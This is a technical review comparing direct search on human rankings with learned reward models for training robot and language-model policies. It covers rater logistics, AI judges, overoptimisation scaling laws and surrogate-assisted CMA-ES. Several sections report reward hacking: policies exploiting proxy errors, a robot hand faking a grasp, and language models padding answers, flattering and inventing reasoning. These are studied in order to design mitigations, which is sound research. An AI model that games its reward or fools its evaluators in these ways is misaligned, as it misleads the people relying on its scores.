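Uneven working speeds add to the delay. Suppose 20 raters take ten minutes each on average to send in their answers, and that these times are exponentially distributed. The last answer arrives after 36 minutes on average, and most raters are idle for most of that time. A deadline would help, as the cap on rollout length did for Salimans and colleagues, but the optimiser would have to drop some candidates or rank them on less evidence.

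Extra raters could instead judge a larger population. But for a policy with only a few parameters, a few dozen candidates probably provide most of the information that one iteration can, so adding more won't reduce the number of iterations much.

### Dividing a ranking among several people

Ten handovers are a lot for one person to rank, so a designer might give five to one rater and five to another. The two rankings can't show whether the best handover in one group is better than the worst in the other. To be compared, the groups need at least one handover in common, and even then the combined order may be incomplete.

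The ten handovers also form 45 pairs, which 45 people could compare at the same time. The optimiser could then rank the handovers by number of wins. Choosing pairs one round at a time takes fewer comparisons but more waiting. A Swiss tournament, for example, pairs candidates with similar records in each round. Four rounds of five comparisons provide at most 20 bits of information. A full ranking of ten needs 21.8 bits, but basic CMA-ES uses only the order of the best five, which needs 14.9 bits. The raters could therefore make 20 comparisons over four rounds instead of 45 in one.

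In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found that when people could make only a few comparisons, a Swiss tournament that chose pairs by approximate information gain significantly outperformed the other methods they tested. They aimed to learn preferences for RLHF, but direct search could use the same pairing rule.

With language models, raters can also divide the work by prompt. Each rater takes a different prompt and ranks every candidate's response to it, and the optimiser averages the ranks. Because the same raters judge every candidate, no candidate gains from having a lenient one.

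### Raters with different standards

Rankings remove some differences between raters. If a strict rater scores three handovers 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a generous one scores them 7, 8 and 9, their rankings are identical.

Differences in taste between raters remain a problem. Suppose one person ranks the handovers in odd-numbered iterations and prefers fast ones, while another ranks those in even-numbered iterations and prefers cautious ones. CMA-ES would move its mean towards fast handovers and then back towards slow ones. Because these moves cancel out, the evolution path would stay short and the step size would shrink, as it does near a good policy. The search could then settle on a handover that suits neither person.

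If both people rank every population, the search no longer alternates between their preferences, but it still needs a rule for combining their rankings. Zhang and Ying had their panels vote on each pair, which gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones.

A learner that records who gave each answer can estimate how reliable the raters are. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that does this for several trainers and requests labels for the actions it is least certain about, though its tests used simulated feedback. Fitting a single reward to everyone's answers is riskier. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several preference patterns, which methods built for a single annotator capture poorly.

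### Separating the raters from the training run

With a reward model, the policy can train without waiting for new human judgments. Christiano and colleagues ran judging and training in parallel, so the policy could keep training on the current reward if the judges stopped for the night. The gaps between batches of labels still can't be long, because the reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes.

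The order in which labels arrive also hardly matters for a learned reward model. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues select comparisons in batches before seeing any of the answers, so that many people can work at the same time. A late answer can still be used the next time the model is fitted, while in direct search it would concern candidates that the optimiser has already discarded.

At ten seconds each, 20,000 comparisons would take one person about 56 hours, or 50 people just over an hour. Asghari and colleagues' online method needed about that many comparisons to train a small language model. Once a reward model is trained, machines can do the scoring. On HelpSteer2, a reward model scored 144,000 responses during one four-hour run of ESSA, an evolution strategy. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed 400 hours. Slow human scoring is therefore a reason to learn a reward model whichever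 optimiser trains the policy.

### AI judges

A language model can also judge responses from written instructions, without training on a particular person's rankings, so direct search doesn't have to wait for human raters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 such judges, from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If each judgement used 1,000 input tokens, ESSA's 1,764,000 IFEval queries would cost about $260 to $8,800.

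Comparisons have an advantage over scores with AI judges too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba trained language models on open-ended tasks such as travel planning (*ArenaRL*, 2026). As the policy improved, an AI judge scored nearly all the policy's responses between 0.8 and 0.9, and the random variation in the scores was about as large as the differences between responses. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so a small spread amplifies this noise.

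Their solution is a seeded knockout tournament. To set the seeding, the judge first compares every response with one that the policy wrote without random sampling. The whole tournament takes 30 comparisons for 16 responses, while comparing every pair takes 120. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because AI judges often favour a response because of its position. In their tests, the tournament was almost as accurate as comparing every pair.

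*ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this method and turns a rank into a reward with a simple formula:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N - 1}$$

The best of $N$ responses has rank 0. Four responses get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. These values are proportional to the weights 3, 1, −1 and −3 in ZO-RankSGD. The policy gradient uses the values to change the probabilities of responses, while ZO-RankSGD uses its weights to combine random shifts in the parameters. Neither method fits a reward model to the rankings.

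How well AI judges reproduce human rankings depends on the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge checked responses for specific faults. The AI agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed 88.9% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared, Norman and colleagues found 79% to 85% agreement, excluding pairs the experts called ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common answers and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The two measures probably treat ties differently, which would explain part of the gap.

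Consistent errors harm a search more than random ones do. CMA-ES averages out some random mistakes over many iterations, but a judge that always prefers a certain style will keep pushing the search towards it. Norman and colleagues found two judges that each gave almost the same answers every time but had a strong position bias. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position in about 69% of its judgements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. Swapping the order of the options largely removes this error, but repeating the question doesn't.

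Using several AI judges helps less than using several human judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that one AI judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, but different AI judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time, so the choice of judge can change a ranking. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges were so closely correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. By comparison, a majority of nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right 98% of the time.

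## Does the policy exploit errors in the learned reward, and does direct search avoid this?

Like an AI judge, a learned reward model can have consistent errors. It is usually accurate for behaviours similar to those people have compared. But training changes the policy to raise its score, and the highest-scoring behaviours are often very different from the ones compared, so no human answers have corrected the model's errors on them.

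Suppose the person's true reward for a handover at speed $s$ is $1.5s - 0.5s^2$, which peaks at $s = 1.5$, and every handover ranked so far had a speed between −1 and 1. In that range faster is always better, so a linear reward model, $1.5s$, ranks every pair correctly.

| Speed | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| 5.0 | 7.5 | −5.0 |

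Training on this model helps up to a speed of 1.5. Beyond that, the learned reward keeps rising while the person enjoys the handovers less and less. This overoptimisation is due to distribution shift, because the policy now produces handovers unlike those in the model's training data. More comparisons of slow handovers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model already ranks those correctly.

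Ordinary overfitting is a different problem. A model fitted to very few rankings might reward a high hand only because the best handovers happened to have one, and then make mistakes on new pairs of the same kind. Designers can catch this by testing the model on comparisons it hasn't seen. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons from each of their networks, and adjusted the penalty on large weights so that the loss on those comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. That check can't detect errors on behaviour the policy hasn't yet produced.

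### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also tested training without new labels. They collected all the comparisons at the start, from a policy that had barely learned anything, and then trained on the resulting reward model. A simulated judge labeled the comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so the labels contained no human error.

The results were poor. In Pong, where each player tries to get a ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The policy had maximised a reward model that captured only part of the true reward, probably because a random player loses far more points than it wins. The reward model that did badly in Zhang and Ying's robot tests also had no labels from later in training.

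### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this effect. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

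They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

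The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta$ times that distance. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), where it is 1.36 standard deviations above the starting policy's. The gain falls to 0.83 at twice that distance and to zero at about 55 nats. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at 4 nats, or about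 147 responses per prompt.

Results for single questions are much less regular. In one example, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters scored its answers. The answer the proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The one it scored highest out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

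Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and move it from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to one of 20 nats. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at the peak or how much the policy exploited the proxy.

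More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than training longer on old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on new pairs, four passes gave 0.684, and a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

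### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat training as the selection of a good response from a large pool whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that no method can gain more than

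$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the logarithm is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many normally distributed values improves very slowly as their number grows. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 11%.

The formula also suggests limiting the policy's KL divergence to about $\log(pM)$. A much smaller limit would leave some of the information in the labels unused, and a much larger one would risk overoptimisation. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

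Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, though the peak score clearly grows slowly with $M$. Growth was also slow when they drew the labels at random from a Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

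Methods that learn from stored comparisons have the same problem even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports overoptimisation in RLHF, direct preference optimisation and selection among finished responses.

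### How well the remedies work

Fresh labels address the cause, since they train the reward model on what the policy does now. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score at distance $d$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. By this formula, the peak moves $k$ times as far out and becomes $k$ times as high. That can't continue for long, and they expected the formula to break down at some point.

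*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. It found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how much the policy could change.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Christiano and colleagues averaged three, which reduces the effect of an error made by only one of them. A pessimistic method would use the lowest of the three scores, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, so that the policy gains little from behaviour on which the models disagree. In their review of earlier work, Aouad and colleagues report that both ensembles and pessimism reduce overoptimisation. They also cite a proof by Zhu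 and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, if the data cover the relevant behaviour. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they also cite, concluded that ensembles do not eliminate overoptimisation.

The handover example suggests why. Three linear models trained on slow handovers might have slopes of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7. Even the lowest score keeps rising with speed, so a robot that maximizes the lowest score would still speed up without limit. Pessimism works when the models' errors differ, but here all three wrongly score faster handovers higher at any speed.

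Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty is still useful to a designer who can't measure true quality and so can't tell when to stop.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of parameter updates instead of their distance. They found that updates changed direction much more in runs that exploited the reward than in clean runs. Their method keeps each gradient within a set of directions taken from clean training. On mathematical problems, this delayed exploitation and preserved more of the model's real ability, but it requires clean training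 to supply the directions.

### What fresh rankings avoid

Direct search on human rankings has no learned reward to exploit. In the example with the peak at a speed of 1.5, CMA-ES might also overshoot to 3, but the person would then see those handovers and rank them last, and the mean would move back. The person can still judge behavior unlike anything the policy did earlier. Reward learning approaches this advantage only by gathering labels throughout training.

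Direct search only protects against errors the reward model makes in predicting the labels. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of error, but their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, because the gold scores are correct by definition. Their example of that gap is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball. If the judge can't tell a false grasp from a real one, both get the same rank, and the false one may well be easier to find. CMA-ES could settle on it for the same reason that a policy trained on a learned reward could.

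The same goes for text. The survey mentioned above lists padding, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among the ways language models raise their scores without improving. To the extent that people prefer such answers, direct search on their rankings will produce them even without a reward model.

Direct search may recover faster once the person notices a trick. The person ranks false grasps last in the next round, and the mean of the search distribution immediately starts to move away from them. A reward model's training data still includes the old labels that favoured false grasps, so the designer must discard those labels or collect enough new ones to outweigh them.

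### Lucky winners

A candidate can also come first through luck. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a proxy score $\hat X$ that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and it applies just as well to a person ranking single rollouts. If both parts are normally distributed around zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \, \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

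Suppose ten handover policies differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each rollout. On average, the winning rollout looks 2.2 better than the mean, but the policy behind it is only 1.1 better. The best of the ten policies would average 1.5 better. Late in a search, the candidates are more alike. If the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.2 and that of luck is still 1, the policy with the winning rollout is on average 0.06 better than the mean, while the best policy is 0.31 better.

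Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so this kind of luck slows a search but doesn't reverse its progress. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the eventual fall in their gold scores to behaviour outside the proxy's training data.

Errors also last longer in a learned reward model than in direct search. A reward model's error about fast handovers persists until someone refits the model, so the policy can exploit it for thousands of updates. Luck varies from rollout to rollout, so it gives CMA-ES no consistent error to exploit. A designer can lose this protection by keeping an old winner in the population without retesting it, because a lucky candidate may then survive for many iterations. For the same reason, the final mean is usually a safer choice than the top-ranked rollout.

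Repeating the rankings averages out luck, but not the effect of circumstances that stay the same each time. If the person always takes a full cup while standing on the robot's left, the search will find a handover for exactly that situation, and the rankings won't show how it works with a spoon or on the other side. Varying the situation between rankings helps, as long as all candidates in one ranking are tested in the same situation.

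### An evolution strategy on a learned reward

These advantages come from the judge rather than the optimiser. An evolution strategy that ranks its candidates with a learned reward can also exploit errors in that reward. ESSA, which uses CMA-ES to adjust a few thousand singular values of a language model, provides some evidence of this. On HelpSteer2, Korotyshova and colleagues scored the responses of both ESSA and GRPO with a learned reward model.

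| Measure | Before | ESSA | GRPO on adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in response length | | +19% | +15% |
| Entropy of the generated text | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Relative change in adapter parameters | | 2.403 | 4.233 |

ESSA stayed much closer to the starting model by most of these measures. Entropy, for example, rose by 0.09 under ESSA and by 1.33 under GRPO. But responses lengthened slightly more under ESSA than under GRPO. Needlessly long answers are a common sign of overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues saw them in other experiments with the same set-up as InstructGPT. The added length doesn't prove overoptimisation here, because a longer answer can be better.

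The test on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and safety, comes closer to separating the two. ESSA reached a higher learned reward than GRPO, but GPT-4o's ratings favored neither overall. GPT-4o was not used in training, so the additional reward brought no improvement that an outside judge detected. Because the test compared two trained models, it can't show whether either had passed its peak.

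### Short answers and nonsense

Qiu and colleagues make the strongest case that evolution strategies resist exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close a response's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a few meaningless symbols could score as well as a correct word. They ran each setting four times.

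| Method | Weight of KL penalty | Conciseness score | KL from the start | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, smaller steps | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, larger steps | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

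The evolution strategy never produced nonsense, although nothing in its objective discouraged it. GRPO needed a strong enough KL penalty to avoid this, and the right strength probably depends on the task. GRPO's scores and KL values exclude runs that gave meaningless answers, which may be why GRPO seems to drift least without a penalty.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO samples every token at random, so it eventually finds a symbol that scores well and reinforces it. Their evolution strategy varies only the parameters, and each candidate always picks its most likely next token. Second, an evolution strategy improves the average reward of many policies with nearby parameters, so an exploit that works only at one exact parameter setting adds little to that average.

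Suppose a policy has one parameter, and an exploit adds 5 points to the reward only within a band a tenth as wide as the cloud's standard deviation. Even with the cloud centred on the band, the average gain is 0.2 points. If the band is instead four standard deviations wide, the average gain is 4.8 points. Averaging therefore protects only against narrow exploits. Lengthening answers is probably a broad exploit, since many changes to a model will do it. This fits the results for ESSA.

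The protection should also be weaker for CMA-ES than for the method Qiu and colleagues used, which keeps its cloud of candidates at a fixed size. CMA-ES shrinks its cloud as it converges, so a band that was once too narrow to matter can come to cover most of the candidates. Qiu and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis without direct evidence. They also used a fixed formula with an obvious flaw as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how evolution strategies perform under the subtler errors of a learned reward.

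### Drift and forgetting

Later studies have challenged the claim that evolution strategies preserve a model's other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran Qiu and colleagues' program on smaller models. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO was ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, by a small margin in all but one of the seven.

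The paper also tested the Countdown model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under the evolution strategy it fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after Countdown performance levelled off at around 200 iterations. The evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row. After the first task, the evolution strategy had changed the model's answers on that task slightly less than GRPO had (0.21 nats against 0.38), as Qiu and colleagues would expect. But it changed the model's answers to other questions much more. Training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of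 general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. On instruction-following, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the task, so the rewards there are pure noise, and the noise in successive updates adds up. With $N$ candidates per update, step size $\alpha$, $d$ parameters and $T$ updates, the total movement is about

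$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \approx \alpha \sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

Their settings were $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$, with 100 updates per task. For 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a movement of 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was unrelated to the reward. With GRPO, the parameters moved by 1.0 and 1.8.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the parameters drift but disputes that the drift is harmful. In its tests, evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but most of the individual changes were tiny, and undoing these tiny changes hardly affected performance on the training task. The paper suggests that the forgetting seen by Abdi and colleagues came from overfitting to a training set of only 200 examples.

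How well the model kept its other abilities depends on how they are measured. The figures below are averages for the largest model Ba and colleagues tested, which has 7 billion parameters, over five tasks it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | 80.0% | 80.2% | 78.4% |

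GRPO made the first answer slightly more reliable and the range of answers narrower, while the evolution strategy left both almost unchanged. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also argues that evolution strategies keep a broader distribution of solutions, for the reason Qiu and colleagues gave. But Ba and colleagues worry that an evolution strategy may preserve abilities unevenly when a model learns one task after another.

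A policy can drift far without overoptimising. Gao and colleagues point out that it can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also argues that distance alone can't be used to rank optimisers by vulnerability, because which one exploits a scoring defect depends on where the defect lies.

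Drift can make the policy worse at abilities outside the training task, and rankings on that task can't reveal this. If a person ranks only answers to arithmetic puzzles, neither those rankings nor a reward model trained on them will show that the policy has become worse at chemistry. To find out, the designer has to test abilities that the training never rewarded.

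## Can the two approaches be combined?

A learned reward model reduces the number of human judgements needed, but its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Fresh rankings correct such errors but require many more judgements. Designers can look for a compromise by using the model for a smaller task, such as suggesting what to show the person next, or by building it into the policy.

### A learned ranking that guides the search

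*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents a method designed for swarms of small robots, for which good simulators and reward formulas are both hard to write. In each round, the robot demonstrates one rollout and an expert places it in a ranking of all the rollouts shown so far. A program fits a scoring function to the ranking. An evolution strategy then searches for a policy with a high score, and the robot demonstrates that policy in the next round.

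The function scores behaviour instead of the policy's parameters, because a tiny change to one weight of a neural network can turn a left turn into a right turn. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a rollout by $u$, the share of time spent in each cluster. The score is $w \cdot u$, and a ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM) finds the weights:

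$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i \succ j} \xi_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad w \cdot u_i - w \cdot u_j \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

The better rollout of each pair should score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ allows a pair to fall short of this margin, with a penalty weighted by $C$.

These features require no knowledge of the task, but they don't capture the order of events. A robot that lets go of the cup and then reaches out could get nearly the same score as one that reaches out before letting go.

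A cluster that no ranked rollout has visited has a weight of zero, so the score does not reward the robot for trying anything new. The search therefore adds a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations. The bonus grows after a successful demonstration and shrinks after a failure.

In one test, a simulated robot controlled by a network with 121 weights had to cross a maze. The evolution strategy needed 39 demonstrations on average with a learned ranking, and 140 when it used the expert's preferences directly. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned ranking made the search about ten times faster. A ranking learned from the network weights instead of the behaviour did not speed up the search in the maze.

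A program played the expert in all these tests. The count of demonstrations excludes the rollouts that the expert never saw. The robot performed 70 of these between one demonstration and the next, or about 2,600 before it crossed the maze. The count also excludes the expert's comparisons. Ranking 39 rollouts can take up to 171 comparisons, even with an efficient sorting method, while the plain search takes about 140 because it only compares each candidate with the best so far. In the maze, the expert may therefore have spent less time viewing rollouts without making fewer comparisons.

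Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the expert's work to one comparison per demonstration, between the new rollout and the best so far. To choose the new rollout $u$, the program considers all the weights that fit the earlier answers and looks for a high value of

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w \big[ \max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}}) \big]$$

This is the expected utility of selection, the average value of whichever rollout the expert keeps. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the best handover so far is worth 1.5 under both. A safe candidate worth 1.7 under both has an expected utility of 1.7. A bold candidate worth 3 under one function and −1 under the other has an average value of only 1, but its expected utility is (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25, because the expert would reject it if it were bad and keep the earlier handover. The robot therefore demonstrates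 the bold one. Choosing by information gain could favour a comparison of two mediocre handovers, whereas under this rule a comparison has value only if it might lead to a better handover.

Averaging over every possible $w$ would take too long, so the program instead fits two ranking SVMs, one for the case where the new rollout wins and one for the case where it loses.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill (37 policy parameters) and on simulated cancer treatment (397 parameters). On both tasks, APRIL took about 15 demonstrations to match inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from an expert's example. CMA-ES did not reach that performance within the number of demonstrations tested.

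That is weak evidence about CMA-ES, which ran with its default settings. Its default population is 14 for the car task and 21 for the cancer task, so after 15 demonstrations it had updated its distribution once on the first task and not at all on the second. A program again supplied the preferences. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), a successor to APRIL, also allows for a real user's limited competence.

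With a learned ranking, direct search no longer needs the expert to judge every candidate. The ranking still depends on good features, as a reward model does, and the search can still exploit errors in the score. But the expert sees the result of each search before the next one starts, and so has a chance to correct an exploit after one round.

### A model that pre-screens candidates

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, used a ranking SVM in CMA-ES to reduce the number of times it had to evaluate slow numerical functions. The SVM is a surrogate, a stand-in that is faster to compute than the true function. It scores parameter vectors directly. This approach failed for the maze robot, but it can work when small changes in the parameters have small effects.

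The surrogate should be rank-based because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates. Cubing the objective would not affect CMA-ES, but it would change a surrogate fitted to the values, which might then favour different candidates. A ranking SVM uses only the order, and it performed almost identically on a test function and on that function's fourth root. Human rankings also provide no values for a surrogate to fit.

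The SVM also borrows the covariance matrix $C$ to measure how similar two candidates are:

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left( -\frac{(x - x')^\top C^{-1} (x - x')}{2 s^2} \right)$$

Here $s$ is the average distance between training points. If the search distribution is wide in height and narrow in speed, a difference in height counts less than an equal difference in speed. Giving the surrogate this information takes almost no extra computation.

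In each iteration, the program draws 500 candidates from the CMA-ES distribution and ranks them with the surrogate. It then picks a normal-sized population, mostly from near the top but partly at random, because a population of near-identical top candidates would disrupt the adaptation of the covariance matrix. It evaluates only a third of this population with the true function, always including the candidate the surrogate ranks highest, and uses the surrogate to help rank the rest.

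Using the surrogate made CMA-ES about two to four times faster on several functions with up to 20 parameters. The surrogate did badly on Rastrigin's function, which has many local optima, because it tended to speed up convergence to the wrong one.

A more cautious version would have a person rank every candidate that passes the screen. If the surrogate wrongly favours slow handovers, the person sees only fairly slow ones but ranks the fastest of them first. This moves the mean back towards faster handovers and gives the surrogate a correction to learn from. The mistake wastes judgements but can't place a bad handover above a good one.

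The screen can still bias the search through the candidates it hides. If the person doesn't care about speed, ordinary CMA-ES has no average drift in speed. But if the screen favours slow handovers, every population would be slower than the mean of the search distribution, and the mean would drift towards slower handovers.

### How long to trust the surrogate

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, gave the surrogate more control. CMA-ES runs for $\hat n$ iterations on the surrogate alone, followed by one iteration on the true function. The program then counts the share of pairs in the new population that the surrogate put in the wrong order, and uses a running average of this error, $E$, to set the next lifetime:

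$$\hat n = \left\lfloor \frac{0.45 - E}{0.45} \times 20 \right\rfloor$$

A perfect surrogate is used for 20 iterations, one with a 10% error for 15 iterations, and one with a 30% error for six. At a 45% error, which is close to random guessing, CMA-ES uses only true evaluations. CMA-ES with the surrogate was two to three times faster than CMA-ES alone on functions with 2 to 40 parameters and a single peak or valley. The gain was smaller on functions with several peaks or valleys.

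All of these tests used computed functions, and human judges would create new difficulties. For ten parameters, the default surrogate learns from a single ranking of about 240 recent candidates, but a person using CMA-ES ranks only ten at a time. A designer could train the SVM on the pairs within each ranking, although it would then learn less about how candidates from different populations compare. The surrogate also starts only after ten ordinary iterations, by which time the person would have ranked 100 handovers.

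A person's ranking mistakes would also make the surrogate seem less accurate than it is. If the person orders 75% of pairs correctly, a perfect surrogate has a measured error of 25%, and its lifetime falls from 20 iterations to 8.

Newer surrogates perform better when numerical values are available. In *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES*, Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple curve to the ranks. This surrogate beat plain CMA-ES with a few exceptions but did worse than lq-CMA-ES, which fits a similar curve to the values. More complex models don't necessarily help. In *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization* (2026), a neural-network surrogate wasn't significantly better than any algorithm it was compared with on any test function.

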